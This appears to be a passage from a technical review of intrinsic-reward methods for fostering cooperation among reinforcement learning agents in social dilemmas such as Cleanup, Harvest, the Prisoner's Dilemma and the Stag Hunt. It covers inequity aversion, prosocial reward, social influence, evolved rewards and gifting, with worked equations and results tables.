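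A player with $\beta = 0.5$ who is ahead of another player is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it over. With $\beta = 1$, the player would burn a dollar to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt find that implausible and require $\beta$ to be below 1. They set no upper limit on $\alpha$, which measures envy. A player with $\alpha = 4$ who is behind will give up a dollar if that makes the player ahead lose at least 1.25 dollars. They also assume that $\beta$ is at most $\alpha$, because people in surveys and experiments mind being behind more than being ahead.

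Envy explains behaviour in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a dollar and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish player would accept a single cent. Under the formula, a player with $\alpha = 1$ refuses any share below a third, and one with $\alpha = 4$ refuses anything below 44 cents. People often refuse low offers, and proposers almost never offer less than 20%. An envious player will therefore destroy reward, including its own, to close a gap.

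### Guilt and envy in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. With the Fehr-Schmidt penalties, a player's utilities become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | −4α |
| Player defects | 4 − 4β | 1 |

If $\beta$ exceeds 1/4, guilt removes greed, the incentive to defect against a cooperator, because 3 is then more than $4 - 4\beta$. Players still have an incentive to defect against a defector, called fear, because 1 is more than $-4\alpha$ for any amount of envy. So if both players have enough guilt, each wants to do what the other does, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

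Envy makes the fear worse. Suppose a player thinks its partner will cooperate with probability $p$. Comparing the two rows of the table shows that cooperating is worthwhile only if

$$p > \frac{1 + 4\alpha}{4\alpha + 4\beta}.$$

When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, the player needs to be 75% sure that its partner will cooperate. If $\alpha$ is 4 instead, it needs to be 94% sure.

Fehr and Schmidt derive the same threshold for guilt from a public goods game in which each player gets back a fraction $a$ of every dollar it contributes. A player contributes nothing unless $a + \beta$ is more than 1, and the Prisoner's Dilemma above is the two-player case with $a = 3/4$. Unless both players pass the threshold, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. But if the players move in turn, a selfish first mover has a reason to cooperate with a partner who passes the threshold, because the partner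 will copy the first move.

### Comparing rewards over time

The formula needs one payoff per player, but agents in Cleanup or Harvest receive small rewards at different moments. Two agents that take turns eating apples are equal over any long stretch, yet their rewards differ on every step on which one of them eats. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Each agent has a smoothed reward, or trace,

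$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t,$$

where $r_i^t$ is its extrinsic reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ is another number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the trace fades. The agent then learns from

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0).$$

This is the $u$ in the previous section's actor-critic update, where a selfish agent uses only $r$. The original paper misprints the last sum, but *Fairness over Equality* gives it correctly. The agents observe everyone's trace at every step.

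After trying many values, Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. In the one-shot game, that is too little guilt to remove the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it lowers the payoff for exploiting a cooperator only from 4 to 3.8, still well above the 3 for mutual cooperation.

The traces make this small coefficient much more powerful. As an illustration, assume that a trace keeps 0.95 of its value from one step to the next, and that one of five agents eats an apple while the other four have nothing. The agent is now 1 ahead of each of the others, so its guilt on that step is 0.05. On the next step its lead is 0.95 and its guilt is 0.0475, and so on. The total comes to

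$$0.05 \times (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \cdots) = \frac{0.05}{1 - 0.95} = 1,$$

which cancels the whole reward for the apple. If the learning algorithm also discounts later penalties at 0.99 a step, the total is 0.84. An apple that the agent eats while the others are eating at the same rate costs it nothing.

The total penalty depends heavily on how fast the trace fades. *Fairness over Equality* uses $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, so a trace keeps about 0.89 of its value each step, and the same single apple would produce a total guilt penalty of 0.46. The coefficient $\beta$ alone therefore doesn't determine how strongly guilt affects an agent, so comparing $\beta$ across papers can be misleading.

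The same arithmetic gives very large penalties for envy. With $\alpha = 5$, an agent that has nothing loses 1.25 on the step when another agent eats an apple. With the assumed decay factor of 0.95, it loses 25 in total as the trace fades.

### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in both games and compared them with selfish agents that used the same learning algorithm. The selfish agents failed to reach a good group outcome in either game.

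In Cleanup, groups in which all five agents had guilt learned to keep the apples growing. Two agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high. Envy did not have this effect, even though envious agents could use the fining beam on anyone who stayed in the field.

Harvest gave the opposite result. When all five agents had guilt, they did only slightly better than selfish agents. Envy produced a much larger improvement, and a single envious agent among five was enough. It used the fining beam on agents that overharvested, and the apples lasted longer. (In three small two-player games with buttons for moving or removing apples, the researchers also checked that the penalties changed behaviour as the economic model predicts.)

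These penalties may work by changing the payoffs for cooperation and defection. Hughes and colleagues argue that they also give agents earlier feedback. The damage from taking too many apples comes hundreds of steps later, but guilt penalizes the agent right away, and envy gives another agent a reason to fine the offender while the overharvesting is still going on. When the researchers delayed the intrinsic reward to test this, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest.

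This is good evidence for the early-warning explanation. A delay leaves the sum of the penalties over an episode nearly unchanged, but moves each one away from the action that caused it. If only the total mattered, delayed penalties should have worked almost as well as immediate ones. However, discounting makes a late penalty count for less, so the delay also weakens the incentive somewhat.

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in a four-player version of Cleanup. The paper's explanation is that agents in that version need the group's reward to learn at all, while inequity aversion still relies mainly on individual rewards. Agents trained on the collective reward did learn, but one monopolized the apples while another mostly cleaned. This doesn't refute the original 2018 result,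 because the groups and the versions of the game differ, but it suggests that guilt works only under fairly specific conditions.

### Why each penalty suits one game

Hughes and colleagues explain the difference between the games with a Schelling diagram for the short run, when the damage from defection has not yet occurred. A defector's payoff $d$ is then always higher than a cooperator's payoff $c$. Neither payoff depends on $x$, the number of cooperators among the $N$ agents, where $N$ is large, so the diagram consists of two flat lines with defection on top.

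Guilt affects only the defectors, since cooperators are not ahead of anyone. A defector is ahead of the cooperators, who make up a fraction $x/N$ of the group, by $d - c$. Its payoff falls to

$$d - \beta\,(d-c)\,\frac{x}{N}.$$

The more agents cooperate, the more guilt a defector has, and cooperation becomes the better choice once $\beta x/N$ exceeds 1. (The appendix that contains this argument uses $\alpha$ for guilt and $\beta$ for envy, the reverse of the paper's main text. The formulas here follow the main text.)

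This condition would require $\beta$ to be greater than 1, because $x/N$ is at most 1. Fehr and Schmidt exclude that range, in which a player throws away money just to reduce its lead. A much smaller $\beta$ was enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma because cooperating also gave the partner something, whereas leaving an apple alone in Harvest gives nobody anything in the short run. The argument works only because the traces accumulate an agent's lead over time. A steady lead of one apple per step builds up to $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ in the traces, which is 20 if they keep 0.95 of their value each step. A $\beta$ of 0.05 then acts like a $\beta$ of 1, which only just reaches the limit. If the traces kept 0.98 of their value each step, it would act like 2.5, and cooperation would pay once more than 40% of the group cooperated.

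Envy works differently, because it affects cooperators directly and defectors through the fines that envious agents impose on them. A cooperator is behind the defectors, who make up $1 - x/N$ of the group. The appendix assumes that defectors lose reward in proportion to the same gap, so the two payoffs become

$$\text{cooperator: } c - \alpha_C\,(d-c)\Big(1-\frac{x}{N}\Big), \qquad \text{defector: } d - \alpha_D\,(d-c)\Big(1-\frac{x}{N}\Big).$$

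Here $\alpha_C$ is the cooperators' envy and $\alpha_D$ measures how strongly the resulting punishment affects defectors. If $\alpha_D$ exceeds $\alpha_C$ by 2, for example, cooperation is the better choice when fewer than half the group cooperate. Guilt thus supports cooperation only after many agents have started to cooperate, but punishment can support it when few do. This fits the finding that guilt works in groups where every agent has it, while envy can work when only one agent has it.

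The games differ in what agents learn first. Cleanup starts with no apples growing, so agents get hardly any reward until some of them clean. Once several do, guilt can sustain their cooperation. In Harvest, agents first learn to eat every apple they can reach. There is then no cooperation for guilt to sustain, but an envious agent has plenty of others to fine. This account depends on the version of the game. As the previous section described, Willis and colleagues started from a version of Cleanup in which agents had great trouble discovering cleaning at all.

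Hughes and colleagues also point to how easily an agent can learn from each penalty what to do. A guilty agent in Cleanup can reduce its penalty most quickly by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others. In Harvest, an agent's guilt depends on the exact arrangement of apples around everyone, which changes quickly, so the agent learns little from it about which apples to leave. An agent is fined, by contrast, at the time and place of the overharvesting.

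I find this second explanation more convincing than the diagram. The diagram depends on the assumption that fines fall mainly on defectors, which is much of what needs explaining. Hughes and colleagues give two reasons for the assumption: the behaviour that avoids the enforcer may itself be cooperative, and enforcers avoid fining each other for fear of retaliation. Both are plausible for Harvest, but the experiments don't test them separately.

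The difference between the games is also one that the original economic theory would miss. Fehr and Schmidt prove that one sufficiently envious player can sustain full cooperation in a public goods game with punishment, provided that the player is also willing to contribute when the others do. For a single enforcer, the cost of removing one unit of reward from someone else must be less than

$$\frac{\alpha}{(N-1)(1+\alpha)}.$$

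With five players and $\alpha = 5$, this limit is about 0.21. An agent that uses the fining beam loses 1 reward and its target loses 50, a ratio of 0.02, which is about a tenth of the limit. Experiments with people also support the theory. In the final round of public goods games without punishment, 73% of participants contributed nothing, while in one experiment with punishment about 80% contributed everything.

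Yet envy did not help in Cleanup, a public goods game in which agents lose little reward by punishing others. This may be partly because the agents had too little guilt to contribute willingly, which the theorem requires enforcers to do. But the theorem also assumes that players know how to contribute. An agent fined in the apple field learns that the field is risky, but not that it should walk to the river and clean.

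### Exploitation and waste

Guilt doesn't protect an agent against selfish co-players. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents quite exploitable, since cooperation required the whole group to have guilt. In the five-player public goods game from the first section, where a contributor gets back 60 cents of each dollar it contributes, everyone contributing is an equilibrium if all five players have $\beta$ above 0.4. With one selfish player in the group, the other four need a $\beta$ above 0.8 to keep contributing, even if their envy is as low as the theory allows. With two selfish players, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes, however much guilt the other three have.

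Envious agents don't have this weakness, but each successful fine takes 51 reward out of the group. In Harvest, groups with an envious agent lost so much reward to fines that their collective return was far less impressive than the number of apples they ate. People in punishment experiments waste resources in the same way. This is a serious drawback if the designer cares about total reward and not just about preserving the apples.

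Researchers also have to search for coefficients that work, and good values in one game can be useless in another. *Fairness over Equality* repeated the search with a different learning algorithm. In Harvest with ten agents, the best values were $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.05$, close to those of 2018. In the two-player game Coins, where taking a coin of the other player's colour reduces that player's reward, they were $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Envy is 60 times weaker in Coins than in Harvest. It is also weaker than guilt, whereas Fehr and Schmidt assume that people's envy is at least as strong as their guilt. The designer must also choose how many agents have each penalty, and Hughes and colleagues note that this choice matters most when the agents' outcomes are unequal to begin with.

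Finally, the traces count only past rewards. An agent that cleans the river now helps apples grow for others later, but its current penalty doesn't account for those apples. Hughes and colleagues list this as a limitation, especially in games with a lot of chance.

### Combining fairness with altruism

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* replaces the traces with returns, so each agent learns from the rewards that it and the others go on to receive in the rest of the episode. It also gives agents a positive interest in the rewards of others. For two agents with returns $R_{\text{self}}$ and $R_{\text{other}}$, the quantity each agent maximizes is

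$$u = \big(w\,R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-w)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}.$$

The weight $w$ sets how selfish the agent is. When $\rho$ is 1, the formula is a weighted average and inequality doesn't matter in itself. Lower values of $\rho$ give more importance to whichever agent has less. Negative returns need a separate term.

For Cleanup, the researchers chose $w = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$. If the agent earns 9 and the other earns 1, the weighted average is 3.4, but with $\rho$ at 0.2 the agent's utility is only 2.2. An equal split of 5 each gives 5. If the agent earns 1 and the other earns 9, its utility is 5.1, slightly more than for the equal split. These settings make the agent altruistic, weighting the other's return more than twice as heavily as its own, and the fairness term mainly limits this altruism.

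The researchers trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. They counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode. The table shows how many of ten runs ended with both agents as cleaners, and the collective return per step.

| Training | Runs in which both cleaned | Collective return, Cleanup | Collective return, Harvest |
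|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Common reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |

Inequity aversion barely improved on selfish training in Cleanup and did worse in Harvest. In Cleanup, it made rewards more equal mostly because the free-rider left some apples for the other agent, but it didn't increase the amount of cleaning. In Harvest, there was little inequality to reduce, because even selfish agents depleted the apples at about the same rate and earned nearly equal returns. A penalty for unequal rewards has no effect on agents that are equally greedy, which probably also helps explain why guilt did so little in Harvest in 2018.

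Varying the two settings separately gave similar results. More altruism led to more cleaning, but extreme altruism made the work and rewards very unequal. More fairness spread the cleaning and the apples more evenly but didn't change the total amount of cleaning. In Harvest with five agents, moderate changes in fairness made no significant difference, and even an extreme setting only partly prevented the decline in returns.

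The manuscript makes a reasonable case that concern for others' rewards accounts for most of the effect in these two games and that fairness determines who does the cleaning. The evidence is limited, though, because the main comparisons use only two agents, not the groups of five in which guilt originally worked. The manuscript appeared in 2026, but it uses the format of a 2022 conference and comparison methods from that period. Its agents rarely punish free-riders, and they learn from rewards that their own actions may not have caused, the problem of spurious rewards described in the previous section. The coefficients still have to be found by a search.

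### Agents with unequal incentives

All of these experiments assume that agents earn the same reward for the same behaviour, so a difference in reward can indicate that an agent is defecting. *Fairness over Equality* examines what happens when this assumption fails.

Its simplest example has two prisoners who can each cooperate or defect. One has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence, so this prisoner serves at least five years, while the other serves at most three. Even when the prisoner with the conviction exploits the other, the exploiter still serves longer. Comparing their sentences directly therefore makes the exploiter the victim of inequality and gives the exploited prisoner a reason for guilt.

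The same thing happened in training. In a version of Harvest with ten agents, five received 0.5 for an apple and five received 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving and left the apples to the others. The paper attributes this to the heavy penalty they received for falling behind. With the coefficients it used, when a high-reward agent eats an apple, a low-reward agent that is behind loses 0.5 on that step, as much as it earns from eating an apple itself. It loses about 4.6 in total before the trace fades. This can't be the whole explanation, since the low-reward agents could narrow the gap by eating apples. Perhaps the penalties from other agents' apples were so large that the low-reward agents could no longer learn from the effects of their own actions.

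A related method, which penalizes an agent when the ratio of its reward to the others' departs from a target, led to more hostile behavior. High-reward and low-reward agents used the beam about equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. The low-reward agents were evidently aiming at them, since removing a high-reward agent reduced the gap in rewards. A penalty meant to encourage fairness thus gave agents a reason to attack others that might have been cooperating.

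The paper proposes three changes. First, it linearly rescales each agent's trace so that 0 is the lowest value that trace has had so far and 1 is the highest. In the prisoner example, the same rescaling gives both prisoners 1 for exploiting the other, 0.67 for mutual cooperation, 0.33 for mutual defection and 0 for being the only cooperator. Second, the paper multiplies each agent's penalties by a weight, which is higher for agents with more influence on the game. In Harvest, the weight is 4 for low-reward agents and 6 for high-reward ones. Third, agents no longer see everyone's trace. They learn how well another agent is doing when it comes into view, and agents in view of each other share their latest estimates for those out of sight.

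With these changes, both types of agent in Harvest collected apples, used the beam less and made the apples last longer. In Coins with unequal rewards, both agents learned to collect only their own coins, which ordinary inequity aversion had only partly achieved. The revised version also helped when agents earned the same rewards but had different abilities. In a Harvest game where half the agents had a wider beam, ordinary inequity aversion increased the difference between the two types, while the revised version removed it.

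The experiments apply all three changes together, so they don't show how much each one contributes. The weights also give the designer more numbers to set by hand. Rescaling could hide some real unfairness, because an agent that has taken most of the apples is compared with its own wide range of rewards, which makes its high reward look less unusual.

The local version reduces one of the oldest objections to inequity aversion, that each agent must know what all the others are earning, but agents in view must still reveal how well they are doing. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) cites *Fairness over Equality* as recent work on unequal incentives, but considers access to other agents' rewards often unrealistic and argues that it builds some cooperation into the setting from the start. The paper's own agents learn without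 that access.

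## Which other intrinsic rewards promote cooperation?

Inequity-averse agents have to know what every other agent earns, which is often impossible outside a simulator. Researchers have tried several other ways of changing what an agent is rewarded for, and these differ in what an agent needs to know about the others:

| Method | What an agent needs to know about the others |
|---|---|
| Prosocial reward | their rewards |
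| Social influence | their policies, or enough of their past actions to predict the next ones |
| Evolved reward | their rewards |
| Gifts | nothing, but agents need a way to transfer reward |
| Learned incentives | their observations, actions and rewards, and how they learn |
| Self-referenced preferences | their observations and actions |

### Adding the other agent's reward

Prosocial reward is the simplest of these methods. Each agent learns from its own reward plus the co-player's reward multiplied by a weight $w$:

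$$u_i = r_i + w\,r_j.$$

With $w = 0$ the agent is selfish, and with $w = 1$ two agents have a common reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, the weight changes a player's payoffs as follows:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 + 3w | 4w |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 + w |

With a prosocial weight $w$, cooperation is better against a cooperator if $3 + 3w > 4$, and better against a defector if $4w > 1 + w$. Both conditions reduce to $w > 1/3$, because cooperating in this game always lowers the player's own reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Above that weight, cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does, whereas guilt left mutual defection stable.

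For the same reason, a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent, which keeps cooperating and earns 0 a round while the partner earns 4. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, warn about this and suggest strategies that cooperate conditionally in such games. But their own study is on the Stag Hunt, where the difficulty is getting both players to take the risk.

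They write the utility as $(1-\alpha)$ times the agent's own reward plus $\alpha$ times the partner's. This is the same preference on a different scale, with $w = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so a weight of 1/3 corresponds to $\alpha = 1/4$ and equal weights to $\alpha = 1/2$. An agent with this utility should cooperate, or hunt, if the probability that its partner will do so exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{(P-S) - \alpha\,(T-S)}{R+P-S-T}.$$

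With the first section's Stag Hunt payoffs (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), this threshold is $(1-3\alpha)/2$. A selfish agent must be more than 50% sure that its partner will hunt, while an agent with $\alpha = 1/4$ must be more than 12.5% sure. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/3, hunting is better even if the partner is certain not to hunt.

The threshold matters because learners tend to reinforce whatever they start with. If both agents begin above it, each hunts, sees the other hunt, and becomes more confident that the other will keep hunting, whereas agents that both begin below it settle on the safe option. Lowering the threshold enlarges the basin of attraction for hunting, which is the set of starting points that lead to it. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making one of the two agents more prosocial also enlarges this basin. If that agent is prosocial enough to hunt every time, its selfish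 partner learns that hunting earns more reward. A designer who controls one agent and cares only about that agent's reward can therefore benefit from making it prosocial.

They tested this on a riskier Stag Hunt, in which each agent receives 2 if both hunt, 1 if it forages regardless of what its partner does, and less than 1 if it hunts alone. They varied the reward for hunting alone. If it is -10, for example, a selfish agent must be 92% sure that its partner will hunt before it hunts too, and an agent with equal weights must be 46% sure. In this game, equal weights halve the threshold whatever the reward for hunting alone, but never remove it. In the experiments, prosocial reward likewise made hunting more likely without guaranteeing it. One prosocial agent in a pair did almost as well as two.

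The results for larger groups were mixed. With five agents on a star-shaped network, where four agents interact only with the one in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted. When all five agents were connected to each other, making one prosocial had little effect. In the weak-link game, five players choose how much effort to contribute, and the lowest contribution determines everyone's benefit. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. This is probably because a player who raises its effort alone doesn't increase anyone's reward, so adding the others' rewards to its own gives it no reason to go first.

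Peysakhovich and Lerer then tested games played over many steps. In their two-player Harvest (not the apple game of the same name), a young plant gives 1 to whoever picks it, but a mature plant gives 2 to both players. In Markov Stag Hunt, a stag chases the nearer of two agents, and each agent gets 5 if both step on it together. In Escalation, two agents earn a point for each step they take together along a marked path, and if one leaves the path, the other receives a penalty that grows with the length of the streak. The researchers also turned the Atari game Pong into a version of Escalation that agents learned from raw images. Prosocial reward helped agents coordinate in all four games, though the effect was weakest in Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest versions of Harvest.

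A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, an agent that waits lets plants mature, and its partner soon finds a mature one and learns that waiting brings a higher reward. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag usually reaches the agent it is chasing before that agent's partner is near. The agent is punished and learns to avoid the stag, even if it is prosocial.

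Rewarding agents for what others earn also does not determine how the total is divided. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and in Hughes and colleagues' Harvest. Each agent received its own reward plus a multiple of the others' summed rewards. The best multiple was 0.85 in both games, and it raised the collective return. In Cleanup, however, some agents cleaned for the others and never ate, and every solution with a collective return above 20 left at least one agent with no positive return.

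### Rewarding influence over others

The main proposal of Jaques and colleagues doesn't use other agents' rewards at all. An agent receives an intrinsic reward whenever its action changes what another agent is likely to do. For agent $k$, this influence reward is

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,\pi^j(a^j \mid a^k, o^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a}\pi^j(a^j \mid \tilde a, o^j)\,p(\tilde a \mid o^j)\Big].$$

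The left side is co-player $j$'s policy given the action that $k$ took. The right side averages $j$'s policy over the counterfactual actions $\tilde a$ that $k$ might have taken instead, weighted by their probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ are. It is the sum of $p(a)\ln\big(p(a)/q(a)\big)$ over all actions $a$, and it is 0 if $p$ and $q$ are identical. The agent learns from a weighted sum of its extrinsic reward and its influence reward.

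Suppose agent $k$ either moves or stands still, with probability 0.5 each. A co-player that sees $k$ move heads for the apple field with probability 0.9, and one that sees $k$ stand still does so with probability 0.1. Averaged over $k$'s two actions, the probability is 0.5. If $k$ moves, its influence reward is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37,$$

and by symmetry it earns the same for standing still. If the co-player ignored $k$, both actions would earn 0.

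Now suppose $k$ moves only 20% of the time. The co-player's average probability of heading for the field drops to 0.26, close to its probability when $k$ stands still. Standing still now earns $k$ about 0.08, while moving earns 0.92. The average, weighted by how often $k$ takes each action, is 0.25. This is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. Training on the influence reward should therefore lead agents toward actions that carry information about each other, though Jaques and colleagues note that this depends on how learning unfolds. An agent that always took the same action would have no influence in this sense.

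Three experiments used groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. In the first, some agents were influencers, which acted before the others and used direct access to the others' policies to calculate their own reward. The other agents could see what the influencers did, even when the influencers were outside their field of view. One influencer worked best in Cleanup, and three worked best in Harvest. Groups with influencers earned more than groups of ordinary learners or groups whose agents could see one another's actions but received no influence reward.

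A recording from Cleanup suggests how this worked. While the other agents wandered about waiting for apples, the single influencer moved only when it was going after one. When it set off, an agent that couldn't see the apple could infer that one had grown. When it stayed still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that none had. This is one case study from a high-scoring run, so it shows that the influence reward can produce this kind of signalling, but not that signalling explains the results as a whole. The best setting for Cleanup also rewarded the other agents for being influenced, which gave them a reason to respond to the influencer even when its movements carried no useful information.

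In the second experiment, each agent could send one of a small set of symbols to all the others at every step. The part of its network that chose symbols learned from the influence reward, while the part that chose actions learned only from the reward for apples, so a listener had no reason to keep responding to messages that didn't help it earn reward. For most of training, these agents learned faster than agents whose messages were trained on the reward for apples, and in Cleanup the best messages came from training on influence alone. An agent's influence exceeded its average on fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners ignored most messages.

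Across 100 training runs with different settings, agents that were influenced more by others also received more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues take this as evidence that the messages were useful, but the correlation could also arise if better-trained agents both receive more reward and respond more to messages. The researchers add that honest signals may depend on the same agents meeting repeatedly, because a speaker that misleads a listener loses influence over it later.

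In the third experiment, agents no longer had access to each other's policies. Each agent trained a second network to predict what the others would do next, then used the predictions to estimate its own influence. It received the reward only when the other agent was in view, where the predictions were more accurate. This version needs only the others' actions, and it again beat ordinary learners. The table gives the final collective returns and the scores Jaques and colleagues list for inequity aversion.

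| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, with access to others' policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

Each version of the paper's agents surpasses inequity aversion in only one of the two games, although the paper describes its agents as surpassing it. The version with learned predictions, the most realistic of the three, does worse than inequity aversion in Harvest. Each influence score comes from five random seeds of the best setting found in a random search. The researchers also excluded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, since an inactive agent makes it easier for the rest to preserve the supply.

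The influence reward doesn't distinguish helping another agent from obstructing it. Jaques and colleagues say that influence may be uncooperative, and that whether it promotes cooperation may depend on the game and the weight given to the reward. They built a small test game in which one agent is locked in a box and another can either let it out or eat apples, which never run out. Ordinary learners never opened the box, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. But they were rewarded for greatly changing the other agent's behaviour, and locking a free agent in a box would also do that. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents could presumably gain influence by chasing others away with the fining beam. The message channel is safer because listeners can ignore useless messages, unlike fines.

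### Letting evolution choose the reward

In all these methods, the designer has to choose a formula and search for its coefficients. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) instead uses an evolutionary algorithm to find the intrinsic reward. Each agent has a policy network and a reward network with two hidden units. The reward network takes in a decaying record of every agent's recent rewards, like the traces used for inequity aversion, and outputs an intrinsic reward.

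Learning happens on two timescales. Over many episodes, an agent's policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from the sum of its extrinsic and intrinsic rewards. More slowly, evolution compares the returns of a population of 50 agents, copies the more successful networks over the less successful ones, and makes small random changes to the reward networks. Evolution compares returns over whole episodes, which are hard for the faster process to use, so it can favour a reward network that penalizes overharvesting as it happens, long before the damage appears.

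Evolution doesn't automatically favour cooperation, though, because a selfish agent usually earns more than a cooperative one in the same group. In the five-player public goods game from the first section, a contributor earns 40 cents less than a defector who faces the same number of other contributors. If groups form at random, contributors and defectors face the same number of other contributors on average, so evolution favours defectors. If contributors play only with each other, they earn 3 dollars each while defectors earn 1 dollar each, so evolution favours contributors.

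Wang and colleagues compared three ways of grouping and selecting agents:

- With random groups and a separate reward network for each agent, evolved rewards gave no improvement in Cleanup and only a moderate one in Harvest.
- With groups of similarly cooperative agents, the same reward networks produced very high returns. The researchers ranked agents in Cleanup by how much they had cleaned, and in Harvest by how far their return fell below the group's average.
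- With random groups and one reward network shared by all five players, returns were just as high. Evolution selected each policy network by its own agent's return, but selected the reward network by the whole group's return.

Without any intrinsic reward, groups ended with a return near 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest. Grouping similar agents didn't change these returns unless the agents also had reward networks. The shared reward network performed as well as hand-tuned inequity aversion, without a ranking of agents by cooperativeness.

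The shared network succeeds because the designer selects it for the group's total return and gives it to every player, so the result doesn't show that selfish evolution discovers cooperation. This method resembles training on a common reward, except that the common reward guides evolution while each policy still learns from its own combination of rewards. That may avoid some of the credit-assignment problems of a common reward, although Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two directly.

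The evolved reward networks differed between the games. The researchers interpret the Cleanup network as simply rewarding each agent when others are rewarded, which is much like prosocial reward. The Harvest network had two large output weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents also needed to respond to others that took too much. A variant that used the agents' predicted future rewards instead of their past rewards was less stable, probably because the reward network helps little until the predictions are accurate.

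In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) also derive a reward function from how well a group does. They score recorded episodes by how well the group withstands and recovers from a disruption, using the agents' consumption, the number of apples left, inequality, and how long agents go without food. They then fit a reward function that gives higher totals to episodes with better scores. In an apple-harvesting game, agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their own were less likely to exhaust the apples. A person must still decide what counts as a good outcome, but no longer has to translate it into a reward for each step.

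### Rewards that agents give one another

Instead of having a designer change an agent's reward, the agents themselves can pay each other. Lupu and Precup introduced one version of this in 2020 by adding actions that let an agent give away some of its reward. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied gifts that leave the group's total unchanged. If agent $i$ gives $g_i$ and the others divide each gift equally, $i$'s reward changes by

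$$-g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i} g_j.$$

In a game played once, an agent always does better by giving nothing than by taking the same action and giving something. The researchers prove that nobody gives anything in a pure-strategy equilibrium and that the equilibria otherwise stay the same. Gifts of this kind therefore can't make cooperation stable in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Gifts can still affect which equilibrium learners reach when there are several. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues trained agents in Stag Hunts where an agent that hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10, and found that agents that could give gifts were more likely to end up hunting together. The agents gave gifts early in training and later stopped. The researchers say that gifts reduce the risk of hunting, but this explanation seems incomplete. The two players act at the same time, so a gift arrives whether the recipient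 hunts or forages and doesn't change which choice has the higher payoff. The effect must come from how the agents learn while they still sometimes give gifts.

In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent divides its reward among itself and the others in shares that add up to 1. The shares depend on an estimate of the agent's relationship with each co-player, so the agent doesn't have to learn to give by trial and error. For example, if an agent keeps a share of 0.7 and gives 0.3 to one co-player, it gets 0.7 from eating an apple worth 1, and the co-player gets 0.3.

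Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* why agents find it hard to learn useful reward transfers through ordinary reinforcement learning. In their game Escape Room, an agent loses 1 by pulling a lever, which lets another agent leave through a door for a reward of 10. The agent at the door would benefit from transferring 2 to the other for pulling the lever. But the recipient needs many learning updates, usually over several episodes, before the transfer changes its behaviour. The giver's learning algorithm accounts only for rewards within a single episode, where the transfer brings nothing in return.

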